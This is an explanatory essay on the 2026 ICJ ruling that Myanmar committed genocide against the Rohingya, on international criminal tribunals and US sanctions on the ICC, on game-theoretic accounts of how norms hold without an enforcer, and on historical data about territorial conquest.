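In August 2017 Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations in northern Rakhine State, after an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked police and army posts. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* gives the Court's main figures: soldiers and other security forces killed at least 10,000 people, more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh, and attackers wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages.

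In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), nine of fifteen judges at the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide. The majority included Dire Tladi and Hilary Charlesworth, who had both written about peremptory norms as scholars. Becker and Trapp (2026) note in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* that this was the first time the Court had held a state directly responsible for committing genocide.

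The Genocide Convention lists five acts that count as genocide if committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The Gambia alleged four of them. The Court found three, according to Mark Kersten's *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (Justice in Conflict, 2026): killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures intended to prevent births. The fourth was deliberately creating living conditions meant to destroy the group. The Court did not find enough evidence that Myanmar's restrictions on basic goods and services met that description, according to deHahn's *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (2026).

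The judges also ruled on Myanmar's other duties under the convention. They held by 9 votes to 6 that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide, because it did nothing to restrain civilians who joined the attacks. They found by 11 to 4 that it had failed to punish those responsible, and by 14 to 1 that it had not passed the laws the convention requires. The Gambia accused Myanmar of publicly inciting civilians to commit genocide, but the judges rejected that claim by 14 to 1.

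### How the judges inferred intent

Intent was the hardest element to prove. An army that massacres civilians to seize their land commits a terrible crime, but it is genocide only if the army also intends to destroy the group those civilians belong to. Governments rarely write down such an aim. The Court therefore infers intent from a pattern of conduct, provided that genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference.

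Blanchard (2026), in *Intervening to Make an Inference*, traces this test to the cases that Bosnia and Croatia brought against Serbia. In 2007, in the Bosnian case, the Court found genocide only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces had murdered some 8,000 men and boys. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent that genocide, but not for committing it. In 2015, in the Croatian case, it found that neither Serbia nor Croatia had committed genocide. Eleven states intervened in the Myanmar case. Six of them, including Britain, France and Germany, urged the Court in 2023 not to set the threshold so high that findings of genocide became nearly impossible.

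According to deHahn's summary, the majority relied on four groups of facts. Myanmar had long discriminated against the Rohingya and spread hatred of them. Its forces singled out Rohingya villages while leaving non-Rohingya areas in the same places untouched, and the authorities later settled other people on the cleared land. Soldiers committed extreme sexual violence and targeted children. The operations were systematic and very large, and Myanmar's forces killed about 1.2 per cent of the country's Rohingya.

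Myanmar said it had been fighting insurgents. The Court accepted that the insurgent attacks had taken place, but not that counter-insurgency could explain the slaughter of infants. It also held that an army can have several aims at once. Klamberg (2026) explains in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but it need not be the only intent. All the judges accepted this, but they disagreed about what the evidence allowed them to infer.

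The six dissenters were Vice-President Julia Sebutinde, Judges Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue Hanqin and Georg Nolte, and Claus Kreß, whom Myanmar had appointed to the bench for this case. They did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought either forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the operations without any intent to destroy the group.

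Displacement would explain much of the evidence. An army that wanted only to drive the Rohingya out might also burn villages, rape and kill on a large scale to frighten survivors into leaving, and the survival of nearly 99 per cent of the group fits that aim. Displacement is a weaker explanation for the killing of babies and for attacks on people who were already fleeing. The majority was surely right to hold that a court can infer genocidal intent even if an army did not use every opportunity to kill, but the dissenters had to show only that displacement was a reasonable explanation, not that it was the best one.

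Marko Milanovic thinks the majority kept the old definition of genocide but handled evidence more flexibly than before (*Gambia v. Myanmar*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In the Balkan cases the Court could rely on the judgments of a criminal tribunal, but this time it relied mainly on UN investigators. In a second article, *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Milanovic explains that the Court treated the findings of a UN fact-finding mission with some caution because the mission had needed only reasonable grounds to believe them. The Court gave considerable weight to a later UN body that had gathered evidence to the criminal standard, beyond reasonable doubt.

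Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, object that the Court's approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The consent rule contributes to this problem. Because the Court could not rule on crimes against humanity, claimants had a strong incentive to present the atrocities as genocide, and a judge who doubted genocidal intent had to vote against any liability for the killings. If the Court could have ruled on both, the judges could have held Myanmar responsible without resolving the question of genocidal intent.

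The ruling will influence South Africa's case against Israel over Gaza, which is still years from a decision. Kersten expects the Court to reject Israel's argument that a war of self-defence cannot be genocide. However, Milanovic points out that most of the Rohingya victims were already in the army's power, while most deaths in Gaza occurred during hostilities. The Court held that a killing can count towards genocide even if the law of war permits it, but whether an attack complied with that law may still be relevant to intent.

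### Remedies, defiance and delay

The Court ordered Myanmar to investigate suspects, prosecute them where the evidence warrants it, change its law and let displaced Rohingya return safely. Myanmar must also give them back their property or an equivalent, and compensate them for any remaining losses. Within two years it must tell the Court what it has returned and how much compensation it proposes to pay. Later proceedings will set the amount, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026).

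Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair the next day, and its spokeswoman pointed to the nine-to-six vote (AsiaOne, *Myanmar dismisses UN court ruling finding country responsible of Rohingya genocide*, 2026). A week after the judgment, President Min Aung Hlaing announced that Myanmar would not comply with parts of it (Outlook India, *'Inappropriate' ICJ Orders?*, 2026). The court ordered Myanmar to punish those responsible, and its president is an obvious suspect because he commanded the armed forces in 2017.

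The judgment is final and binding, but the Court cannot enforce it. If Myanmar disobeys, The Gambia can turn to the Security Council, where China and Russia have often protected Myanmar and could veto any measure. The split vote does not reduce the ruling's legal force, though it gives Myanmar an argument to use with sympathetic governments.

The judgment came nine years and three months after the killings began. The Gambia sued after two years, and the case took seven more. In that time Min Aung Hlaing seized power in a coup and became president. An officer deciding whether to attack a village has little reason to fear a ruling that is nine years away and applies only to the state.

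Interim orders are much quicker. In January 2020, about ten weeks after The Gambia filed its case, the Court unanimously ordered Myanmar to do everything in its power to prevent genocidal acts, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide* reported. But by then most of the refugees had been in Bangladesh for over two years. Delay matters less for compensation, the return of land and an authoritative record of what happened. The judgment gives the roughly 1.2 million Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh a legal claim that a future government in Myanmar might honour.

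### Trying leaders: Nuremberg and the Criminal Court

The International Court of Justice judges only states. Prosecuting the people who give the orders could deter them more directly, and the victors of the Second World War did this at Nuremberg. The charge of aggression was new, as Kreß (2026) describes in *80 Years After Nuremberg's Foundational Moment*. The Treaty of Versailles had called aggression an offence against morality, and the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact had banned aggressive war without making it a crime for which individuals could be tried. The tribunal nevertheless called starting such a war "the supreme international crime" and convicted twelve German leaders of it in 1946.

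The Soviet Union supplied one of the judges at Nuremberg, although Stalin had waged wars of aggression against Poland, Finland and the Baltic states. The American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, told the tribunal that the law would serve a useful purpose only if it also condemned aggression by the countries sitting in judgment. Selective prosecution did not make the German defendants innocent, but it left open whether the law against aggression would ever apply to a victor. No international court has convicted anyone of aggression since the trials that followed the Second World War.

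The International Criminal Court, which opened in The Hague in 2002, can try individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. About 120 states belong to it, but China, Russia and the United States do not. The court can still try a non-member's citizens for these crimes if they commit them on a member's territory. In March 2023 it issued a warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Mongolia, a member, hosted Putin the following year and did not arrest him.

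The Criminal Court has narrower jurisdiction over aggression than over the other crimes it tries. Members agreed on a definition in 2010 and let the Court begin prosecuting aggression in July 2018, but they excluded citizens of non-member states, even when the victim is a member, and allowed members to opt out. Only a Security Council referral can override these limits, and any permanent member could veto it. In July 2025 the members met in New York to discuss aligning the rules for aggression with those for the other crimes, but they failed to agree and postponed the question until 2029.

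### A special tribunal for Ukraine

To fill this gap, Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, agreed in June 2025 to create a Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine. Its jurisdiction comes from Ukraine's right to punish crimes on its territory, so the tribunal does not need Russia's consent.

Immunity was the main difficulty. In a 2002 case between Congo and Belgium, the International Court of Justice held that a serving foreign minister is immune from prosecution in another country's courts, even for crimes against humanity. It accepted that some international courts might be able to try such a person. Lawyers disagreed about whether a tribunal that Ukraine had created with a regional organisation would be international enough to qualify.

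The tribunal's founders compromised on immunity. The prosecutor can investigate Russia's serving president, prime minister and foreign minister and draw up indictments, but the tribunal must then suspend the case until they leave office or Russia waives their immunity. It can try other senior officials in their absence. The compromise makes the tribunal's convictions harder to challenge, but aggression is a crime that leaders commit, and the tribunal cannot try the most important leader while he remains in power. The International Criminal Court does not recognise this immunity, so its warrant for Putin on the lesser charge already applies.

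The tribunal is also selective, since it covers one war and no one created a similar tribunal for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Widening the Criminal Court's power would address that objection better, but several large states that support a tribunal for Ukraine have opposed this change.

### National prosecutions

Under universal jurisdiction, a national court can try certain grave crimes regardless of where they took place or the nationality of those involved. In January 2022 a German court sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, to life imprisonment for crimes against humanity committed in a Damascus prison. The judges did not need Syria's consent or an international court, but they needed Raslan to be present, which was possible because he had come to Germany as a refugee.

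Immunity usually delays such cases against the highest leaders until they leave office. The House of Lords ruled in 1999 that Chile's former dictator, Augusto Pinochet, could not claim immunity from extradition for torture, because he no longer held office. In July 2025, France's Court of Cassation cancelled a warrant for Syria's Bashar al-Assad because he was still president when judges issued it. Assad had lost power in December 2024, so French judges then issued a new warrant.

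In February 2025 an Argentine court ordered the arrest of Min Aung Hlaing and other Myanmar officials over alleged crimes against the Rohingya. The order is unlikely to lead to a trial while he stays in friendly countries, and as president he can now claim a serving leader's immunity in foreign courts. When such cases bring too much diplomatic pressure, governments also narrow the laws that allow them. Belgium did so in 2003, after victims filed complaints against American leaders and the United States threatened to move NATO's headquarters out of Brussels.

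### American sanctions on the Criminal Court

The United States rejects the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states, and has used sanctions to resist it. In 2020 the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, over an investigation that included American forces in Afghanistan. President Joe Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. That September a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, set aside the American part of the investigation, citing limited resources. The sanctions may have influenced his decision, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

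In November 2024 the Criminal Court issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the war in Gaza. President Donald Trump authorised new sanctions in February 2025, and by the end of that year the United States had imposed them on eight judges and three prosecutors. The sanctions freeze any assets the officials have in the United States and forbid American companies to deal with them. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, said he had lost access to payment cards and ordinary online services, even in Europe. The Associated Press reported that Khan had lost a Microsoft email account and that some human rights groups had stopped working with the Criminal Court for fear of prosecution in the United States.

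The judges continued with the case that had provoked the sanctions, and in July 2025 they refused Israel's request to withdraw the warrant. The sanctions mostly harmed the Criminal Court's daily work, which depends on banks, software and outside investigators. In October 2025 the Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source system, but it has no comparable substitute for banks that do business in dollars.

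## Why a rule without an enforcer can hold: coordination and repeated games

No court or police force can make a powerful state obey a peremptory norm. If it obeys anyway, either it has nothing to gain from a breach or it expects the harm from other states' reactions to exceed the gain. In the second case the norm is self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by keeping it, given how it expects the others to react. Political scientists have worked out when this is possible, mostly by studying how citizens restrain their own governments.

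### Constitutions have no outside enforcer either

In *Law for States*, Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) argue that constitutional law, like international law, has no enforcer above the governments it binds. People often doubt that international law is real law for this reason. A government can enforce traffic law against drivers, but no stronger body enforces the constitution against the government. Courts cannot force it to comply, since judges have no soldiers or money of their own. James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, feared that written rights would be "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. His solution was to give officials selfish reasons to defend constitutional limits. For example, a legislature that wants to keep its own powers will resist a president who tries to take them.

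Some constitutional limits hold even when they go against the immediate interests of powerful people. Popular American presidents leave office after their second term, and states with large populations accept the same number of senators as small ones. One explanation is that those bound by such limits gain from them over time. A party in power may leave its opponents free to speak because it expects to be in opposition one day. Levinson later developed the comparison between constitutional and international law into a book, *Law for Leviathan* (2024).

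The comparison answers an objection of principle, but it is not very reassuring in practice. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of only sixteen years. In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Mittal and Weingast (2013) conclude that even the US Constitution, which was otherwise self-enforcing by about 1800, was not self-enforcing on slavery, over which the country later fought a civil war.

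States also have fewer means of punishment than citizens, who can sometimes remove a government that breaks the rules. Foreign states can usually only make breaking them less worthwhile.

### How a ruler divides its opponents

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the policing of a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. In the basic model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens to stay in power. If the ruler seizes property and both groups resist, the ruler falls. If only one group resists, it loses its property anyway and is worse off for having resisted. So each group wants to resist only if it expects the other to resist too.

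The ruler can make coordination harder by robbing one group and sharing the proceeds with the other. The favoured group then has an immediate reason to stay quiet, even though it may be the next victim. The limit on the ruler holds only if each group reacts to an attack on the other as it would to an attack on itself.

Weingast applies this to England in the 1680s. The Crown first moved against the Whigs, with the support of their Tory rivals. The two parties united only after King James II turned on the Tories too. They replaced James in the Glorious Revolution of 1688 and 1689, and drew up a list of things no monarch was allowed to do. The list gave both parties the same test for judging later kings.

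Aggressors use the same tactic against other states. When Germany offered the Soviet Union a share of eastern Europe in August 1939, it bought off the neighbour best placed to resist its invasion of Poland.

*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) extends Weingast's model to a large number of citizens, where removing the ruler takes some minimum number of protesters. Even if everyone can see exactly what the ruler does, one stable outcome is that the ruler takes everything and nobody protests, because a lone protester would be worse off and change nothing. There can also be a stable outcome in which the ruler behaves well for fear of mass protest. The citizens have the same interests in both outcomes, and only their expectations of one another differ.

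If a peremptory norm rests partly on states' expectations of one another, it can weaken quickly even when no government's interests have changed, because a few unpunished breaches may persuade states that others will no longer react.

### A public test for what counts as a breach

Citizens or states cannot punish together unless they agree on what deserves punishment. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) shows how law can supply that agreement even without police to enforce it.

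Their model has one seller and two buyers. The seller can sometimes save money by cutting corners on a delivery to one of them. Only a boycott by both buyers would hurt the seller enough to deter this. The buyers do not care about each other's losses. They also have different, private ideas of what counts as a bad delivery, so neither can judge the other's complaints, and the seller cannot predict what will provoke a boycott.

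An institution with no power to punish anyone can solve this problem by publicly classifying deliveries as wrongful or acceptable, using reasoning that all three parties can follow. Each buyer then boycotts the seller for one period after a wrongful delivery to either buyer. The classification only has to match a buyer's own opinion often enough that the protection is worth an occasional boycott on the other buyer's behalf.

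A buyer still needs a reason to make sacrifices for a boycott over someone else's loss. In the model, each buyer joins to protect itself, because a boycott works only if both take part. If one buyer stays out, the other buyer and the seller conclude that it no longer values the arrangement, and the seller is free to cheat from then on.

Hadfield and Weingast derive several features of the rule of law from this arrangement. The rules must be general and stable, so that buyers can predict how the institution will treat future cases, and they must be public and clear. Someone must make the final decision in doubtful cases, which may be why most developed legal systems have a single supreme court. Peremptory norms meet these requirements only in part. The International Law Commission's list is public and fairly stable, but the International Court of Justice cannot settle every doubtful case,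 because it needs the consent of the states involved.

The rules must also serve the interests of everyone whose help in punishing is necessary, but they need not serve anyone else's. Suppose the two buyers belong to an elite and a third buyer is a peasant whose boycott would add nothing. The arrangement can then be stable even if it ignores every wrong done to the peasant. Similarly, governments need each other's help against an aggressor, but not the help of each other's prisoners or minorities. The theory therefore explains a ban on attacking other states more easily than a ban on torture or genocide at home.

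The theory explains how legal order lasts, but not how it begins. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) admit that they cannot yet say how to build legal order where none exists.

### Punishment by exclusion

The boycott in this model is an example of outcasting, the term Hathaway and Shapiro use in *Outcasting* (2011) for denying a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation and membership. Medieval Iceland had courts but no police, and its courts could declare a man an outlaw, whom nobody was allowed to shelter or feed. Another example is the medieval Church's practice of excommunicating people.

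Hathaway and Shapiro find the same method throughout international law. Members of the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restrict trade in those chemicals with non-members. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a member that wins a case can suspend trade benefits for a loser that refuses to comply. In Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011), a summary of their argument, they stress that this is much more than shaming because the lawbreaker loses something it wants.

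Organisations adjust the method to make up for its weaknesses. If excluding a lawbreaker would hurt the states that do it, the rules can make exclusion mandatory. If the victim is too weak to retaliate effectively, the rules can bring in third parties. If states might punish too eagerly, the rules can require a court ruling first or limit the size of the penalty. The law on peremptory norms uses these devices unevenly. It requires every state to refuse to recognise a situation created by a serious breach, but it does not settle whether uninjured states may take countermeasures.

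Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge three limits to exclusion. It works only on a state that benefits from cooperation, so it has little effect on a country as isolated as North Korea. Because it is nonviolent, it cannot physically stop an army in the middle of a massacre. It also favours powerful states over weak ones. In 2007, for instance, a WTO arbitrator allowed Antigua and Barbuda to suspend $21 million a year in obligations to the United States in a dispute over online gambling. The sum was trivial for the American economy, and the United States kept its restrictions.

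### When a breach does not pay

A simple calculation shows how much exclusion it takes to deter a breach. Suppose a state gains g once by breaking a norm, and in every later period k other states each impose a loss of p on it. The violator cares less about later losses, so it multiplies each one by a discount factor d for each period of delay. If d is 0.9, a loss of 1 counts as 0.9 today if it comes in the next period and as 0.81 if it comes in the period after that.

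The total loss from one punisher is p multiplied by d + d² + d³ and all the later terms, which add up to d/(1−d). With k punishers, a breach does not pay if

g ≤ k·p·d/(1−d)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 states could punish a violator, that the violator gains 60, and that each punisher imposes a loss of 1 per period. At d = 0.9, the losses from each punisher total 9. Six punishers would impose a total loss of 54, which is less than the gain, while seven would impose 63, which is enough to outweigh it.

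| Case | Total loss from each punisher | Punishers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9.0 | 7 |
| Violator is half as exposed (p = 0.5) | 4.5 | 14 |
| Violator is impatient (d = 0.7) | 2.3 | 26, so deterrence fails |
| Punishment stops after ten periods | 5.9 | 11 |
| Punishment starts only in the ninth period after the breach | 3.9 | 16 |
| Gain is only 30 | 9.0 | 4 |

If the victim is the only state that punishes, the violator gains 60 and loses only 9. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist scholar of international relations, made essentially this complaint. He thought international law was primitive because its enforcement depended on the balance of power between the violator and its victim. Third states can correct that imbalance, but only if enough of them join in and keep punishing. If they lift their sanctions after ten periods, eleven states have to take part instead of seven.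 Waiting for a court raises the number further, as the table shows for a nine-period delay.

Another way to protect a norm is to reduce what a violator can gain, as in the last row of the table. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* describes the same idea in domestic politics. If a constitution limits what the winners of an election can do to the losers, the losers have less reason to fight the result. Among states, a government that can buy oil on an open market has less to gain from conquering an oilfield.

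The formula assumes that the violator gains only once, but conquered land can yield a gain in every period. Suppose it yields 6 per period, starting immediately. At d = 0.9 this is again worth 60 in total, and seven punishers are enough. For the impatient state at d = 0.7, the same land is worth only 20, so deterring it takes nine punishers rather than 26. Impatience is therefore most dangerous when the benefits of a breach come early and the losses come late, as when a leader needs a quick victory to stay in power.

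In reality, punishers are also far from equal. Losing access to the American financial system hurts a country much more than losing its trade with Luxembourg, so which states punish matters more than how many. The calculation also assumes that the violator predicts the reaction correctly. Even when enough states are ready to punish, they may fail to deter a government that expects a quick victory and a divided response.

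### Why each state would rather let others punish

In the discussion so far, the punishers have acted automatically. Real governments have to decide whether to join in, and sanctions hurt the countries that impose them. In 2021, for example, the European Union bought about 45 per cent of its imported gas from Russia.

Suppose that punishing reduces a state's payoff by 1 per period, starting now. At d = 0.9, the total loss is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Suppose also that the state would lose 40 if the norm collapsed, because it might become a victim itself, and that there is a 0.1 chance that its own participation decides whether the norm survives. Punishing then prevents an expected loss of only 0.1 × 40 = 4, so the state is better off abstaining unless abstaining brings a penalty of at least 6.

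This is second-order free riding, in which states leave the burden of punishing violators to others. It can defeat a norm that everyone wants to keep. If the norm's collapse would make each of 20 states lose 40, the total loss would be 800. Seven states could prevent the collapse by punishing violators, at a combined loss of 70, but each state calculates separately and stays out.

A state would punish voluntarily only if its chance of being decisive were at least 0.25, which is hard to reach in a large group. In a group of 20, a state is decisive only if exactly six of the other nineteen punish. If those nineteen decide independently and each has the same probability of punishing, the chance of this is never more than about 0.19. Hadfield and Weingast's two buyers avoid the problem because a boycott always needs both of them.

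Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, describe the same problem inside NATO. In March 2025 President Donald Trump told the US Congress that the United States would get Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, "one way or the other". Most allies may want a norm against coercing a fellow member, but each would rather leave the burden of confronting the strongest member to someone else. Adl and Williams tested their theory by having AI models play the governments involved, so their results are weak evidence of what real governments would do. But the incentive to leave the confrontation to others is real, and it is stronger when the violator also protects the states that might punish it.

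One way governments can reduce free riding is to penalise abstention. In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled business for Russia's war industry, and some banks in Turkey and China then restricted payments from Russia. But penalising abstainers is also a burden, and someone has to be willing to take it on. A powerful state with a large interest in the outcome may do so, but enforcement then depends, again, on what that state wants. International law offers little help because it obliges states to react to serious breaches but sets no penalty for failing to do so.

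Another method is a conditional pledge. Suppose seven states agree to impose sanctions only if all seven take part. Each state is then certain to be decisive, so giving up 10 to save 40 is worthwhile. European Union sanctions work somewhat like this. They need the agreement of all 27 members, but this allows any member with close ties to the violator to block them.

Some states will also punish violations without any special arrangement because they have more at stake. A neighbour that expects to be the next victim might lose 150 if the norm collapsed. Even if its punishment had only a 0.1 chance of deciding whether the norm survives, it would be giving up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 15.

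Governments can also choose measures that do little harm to themselves. In the example, a state will join in voluntarily if it loses less than 0.4 per period by doing so, and refusing to recognise an annexation often harms a state less than imposing a trade embargo. This fits the reaction to Russia's annexations in Ukraine, which many more states rejected than punished with sanctions. But such measures usually hurt the violator less too. If each state's measure causes a loss of only 0.1 per period, the violator loses 18 when all 20 states act and gains 60 from the breach, so a breach can still benefit the violator even when almost every state condemns it.

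### What vagueness costs

An unclear rule lowers the number of punishers a violator should expect. Suppose twelve of the 20 states are willing to punish a clear breach. The violator would lose 108, far more than the 60 it gains. Now suppose the twelve are just as willing to protect the norm, but the rule is so vague that each has only an even chance of deciding that a breach has occurred. The expected number of punishers falls to six and the expected loss to 54, so the violator has a net gain on average.

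Vagueness also gives reluctant states an excuse. If a government keeps trading with an obvious aggressor, others can infer that it is unwilling to defend the norm. But when it is unclear whether a state has broken the norm, the government can say it is not convinced, and others cannot tell whether it is being honest. Hadfield and Weingast suspect, but have not proved, that collective punishment can survive only a limited amount of such ambiguity.

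A violator therefore gains by creating doubt, even if it persuades almost no one that it is right. A public vote can reduce that doubt. When the General Assembly voted on Russia's invasion in March 2022, each government learned how the others classified the invasion and that the others knew this too.

A precise rule can work less well than a vague one, because some states may refuse to accept it. In the example, if 18 states will defend a vague rule and each has an even chance of recognising a breach, nine will punish it on average. If only six states will defend a precise rule, six will punish a breach, which is too few. Precision helps most when states can add it without losing supporters, as they largely did when they defined genocide and torture by treaty.

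### Is compliance just a coincidence?

All of this assumes that some states would gain from a breach and that fear of punishment restrains them. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner doubted that this explains much. They argued that much apparent compliance is a "coincidence of interest", in which states do what they would have done without the rule. They accepted that two states can cooperate by threatening to retaliate against each other, but were much more sceptical about cooperation in large groups.

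In their later article, Goldsmith and Levinson illustrate the realist view with genocide. A realist would say that most governments do not commit it because they have no interest in doing so or would lose more than they gained, regardless of the law. Similarly, many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never wanted nuclear weapons or could not have built them. In the formula, g is zero or less for these states, so they comply even if nobody would punish them. A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence that the law has any effect.

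One reply comes from institutionalists, who use game theory to explain cooperation between states. They argue that in many areas a state could gain in the short run by cheating, but holds back because it expects to lose more later. For instance, an army could save food and guards by mistreating its prisoners, but it wants its own soldiers to be treated well if the enemy captures them. Law helps by defining cheating and making it easier to detect. This reply is convincing for rules that rest on reciprocity, but much less so for rules against genocide or torture inside one country, because other governments will not retaliate by abusing their own citizens.

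Constructivists, who study how ideas shape politics, object that the sceptics take states' interests as given. They argue that living under a rule can change what a government wants. The legal scholar Harold Koh describes how states internalise international rules by writing them into national law, which officials then follow like any other law. On this account, the norm against slavery deters slave-holding and has also helped to make it something that hardly any government would consider. Today's compliance is also consistent with the reverse explanation, that people turned against slavery first and the law merely recorded the change.

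The sceptics and the theorists of self-enforcement agree that states obey rules when doing so serves their interests. They disagree about what would happen if the shared rule disappeared. Behaviour would stay the same if states' interests merely happen to coincide with the rule, but if compliance depends on expected punishment, some states would begin to do what they now avoid. The useful evidence therefore comes from states that had both the means and a motive to break a norm. Counting all the states that never invaded anyone proves little, because the count includes states that lacked one or the other. The history of conquest offers more useful cases than the history of most other norms.

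The sceptical argument is a strong warning against crediting the law with every peaceful border, but a weaker reason to do without the law, because interests change. A government with nothing to gain from conquest today may have much to gain after a coup or the discovery of a gas field, and by then other states will find it hard to agree on a rule. The philosopher Dennis Patterson noted in a review for Jotwell that even if game theory explains why states follow international law, it cannot settle the law's normative status.

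### Five conditions

The theory implies five conditions for a prohibition to hold among states that nobody commands:

1. **Other states can see a breach.** In Fearon's model, if citizens see only how the ruler treats them personally, and small protests go unnoticed, the ruler always takes everything. Regular elections help because everyone notices when a ruler cancels them. Satellites can see an invading army, but they cannot see inside a torture cell.
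2. **States agree on what the rule forbids.** They need the same answer in the particular case, and they need to know that the others have reached it too.
3. **The violator is exposed.** It must want something that the punishers can withhold, such as trade, finance, technology or legal title to land.
4. **Enough states are willing to punish.** They must expect to gain by taking part, either because the cost is low, because their own participation matters or because abstaining is expensive.
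5. **There is a future in which they can still punish.** The violator must care about later losses, and the breach must not leave the other states unable to impose them.

Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another, within limits. Fourteen punishers can deter a state half as exposed as the one that seven could deter. But if the violator has no exposure, or if nobody will be able to punish it afterwards, the right-hand side of the formula is zero, and adding willing states cannot deter any breach that brings a gain.

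## The record on aggression and conquest

Scholars broadly agree that since 1945 states have rarely conquered whole countries and have taken much less land by force than in the nineteenth century. They disagree about whether small seizures have also declined, and about how much of the change is due to the ban on conquest.

Most of the data concern conquest, which is narrower than aggression. A state that bombs its neighbour's capital and then withdraws may have committed aggression without taking any land. Aggression could therefore be common even if conquest is rare.

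### Four ways of counting

*The Territorial Integrity Norm* (Zacher 2001) counts how many wars over territory between 1648 and 2000 ended with land changing hands. About 80 per cent did before 1945, compared with 12 of 40 (30 per cent) afterwards, and aggressors had no major success after the mid-1970s. These figures don't measure how often states attempted conquest, and 40 territorial wars in 55 years is not a small number.

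In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Of 207 states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2000, 66 died, 50 of them violently. Nearly all the violent deaths occurred by 1945. States caught between two rivals, such as Poland, Korea in 1905 and Estonia in 1940, were especially vulnerable (examples from Almendron's *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine*).

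Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that conquest began to lose its legal force with the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which banned aggressive war. Their figures come from the Correlates of War project, an academic database on conflict. Between 1816 and 1928 there was about one conquest every ten months, and conquerors took an average of 295,000 square kilometres a year, eleven times the area of Crimea. After 1948 there was about one conquest every four years, and the average fell to 15,000 square kilometres a year. A typical state's annual risk of losing land to a conqueror fell from 1.33 per cent to 0.17 per cent.

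In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) counted attempts at conquest, including failed ones. He found that attempts to take whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. An updated dataset in his book *Taking Territory* contains 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). That averages about 1.6 a year, although the period includes the 1930s and the Second World War.

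Altman also found that the method of conquest has changed. Before 1945, a conqueror often started a war and then occupied a large area. Today a state more often seizes a small area and then tries to avoid a war, a tactic called a fait accompli. The targets increasingly have few inhabitants and no garrison, which makes a military response less likely, but the attacker can still miscalculate. In 1999, for example, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts in the Kargil district of Kashmir that Indian troops had left for the winter, and India fought for two months to get them back.

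The seized land is often worth little. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that its economic or ethnic value usually cannot explain these seizures. They point to officers' career ambitions and the wish for others to see the seizure. Such motives make deterrence harder because the attacker's reward does not depend on keeping the land for long.

### Why the counts differ

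Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Total area depends mostly on a few huge conquests, while a count of attempts gives an islet the same weight as a province. The 95 per cent fall that Hathaway and Shapiro found in the area conquered each year is therefore compatible with small seizures continuing at much the same rate.

The baseline matters just as much, because the years from 1816 to 1928 include the European partition of Africa, which could happen only once. By 1914 the empires had claimed most of the land they could easily take, so the area conquered each year would probably have fallen whatever the law was. The nineteenth century was also less lawless than the comparison implies. Goettlich's *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* finds restraint about conquest within nineteenth-century imperialism, challenging the view that it was a product of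 the order built after 1945. In 1856, for instance, the European powers promised to respect the territorial integrity of the Ottoman Empire, though they later took several parts of it.

Hathaway and Shapiro compare the years before 1928 with those after 1948. The two decades in between were among the worst in history for conquest. They treat this period as a transition and stress that the victors reversed most of the conquests. This is reasonable as history, but it weakens the case that the 1928 pact caused the decline in conquest, because by 1948 the world also had the UN Charter, atomic bombs and a dominant United States.

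Researchers must also decide which entities can count as victims of conquest. The Correlates of War's *Territorial Change (v6)* (2019) includes only changes that involve at least one recognised state, so it does not count a government that crushes a breakaway region as a conqueror, even if the region had its own army and administration. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) tests whether the norm explains why fewer states have died since 1945, and its companion chapters extend the question to "territorial contenders" such as these breakaway regions.

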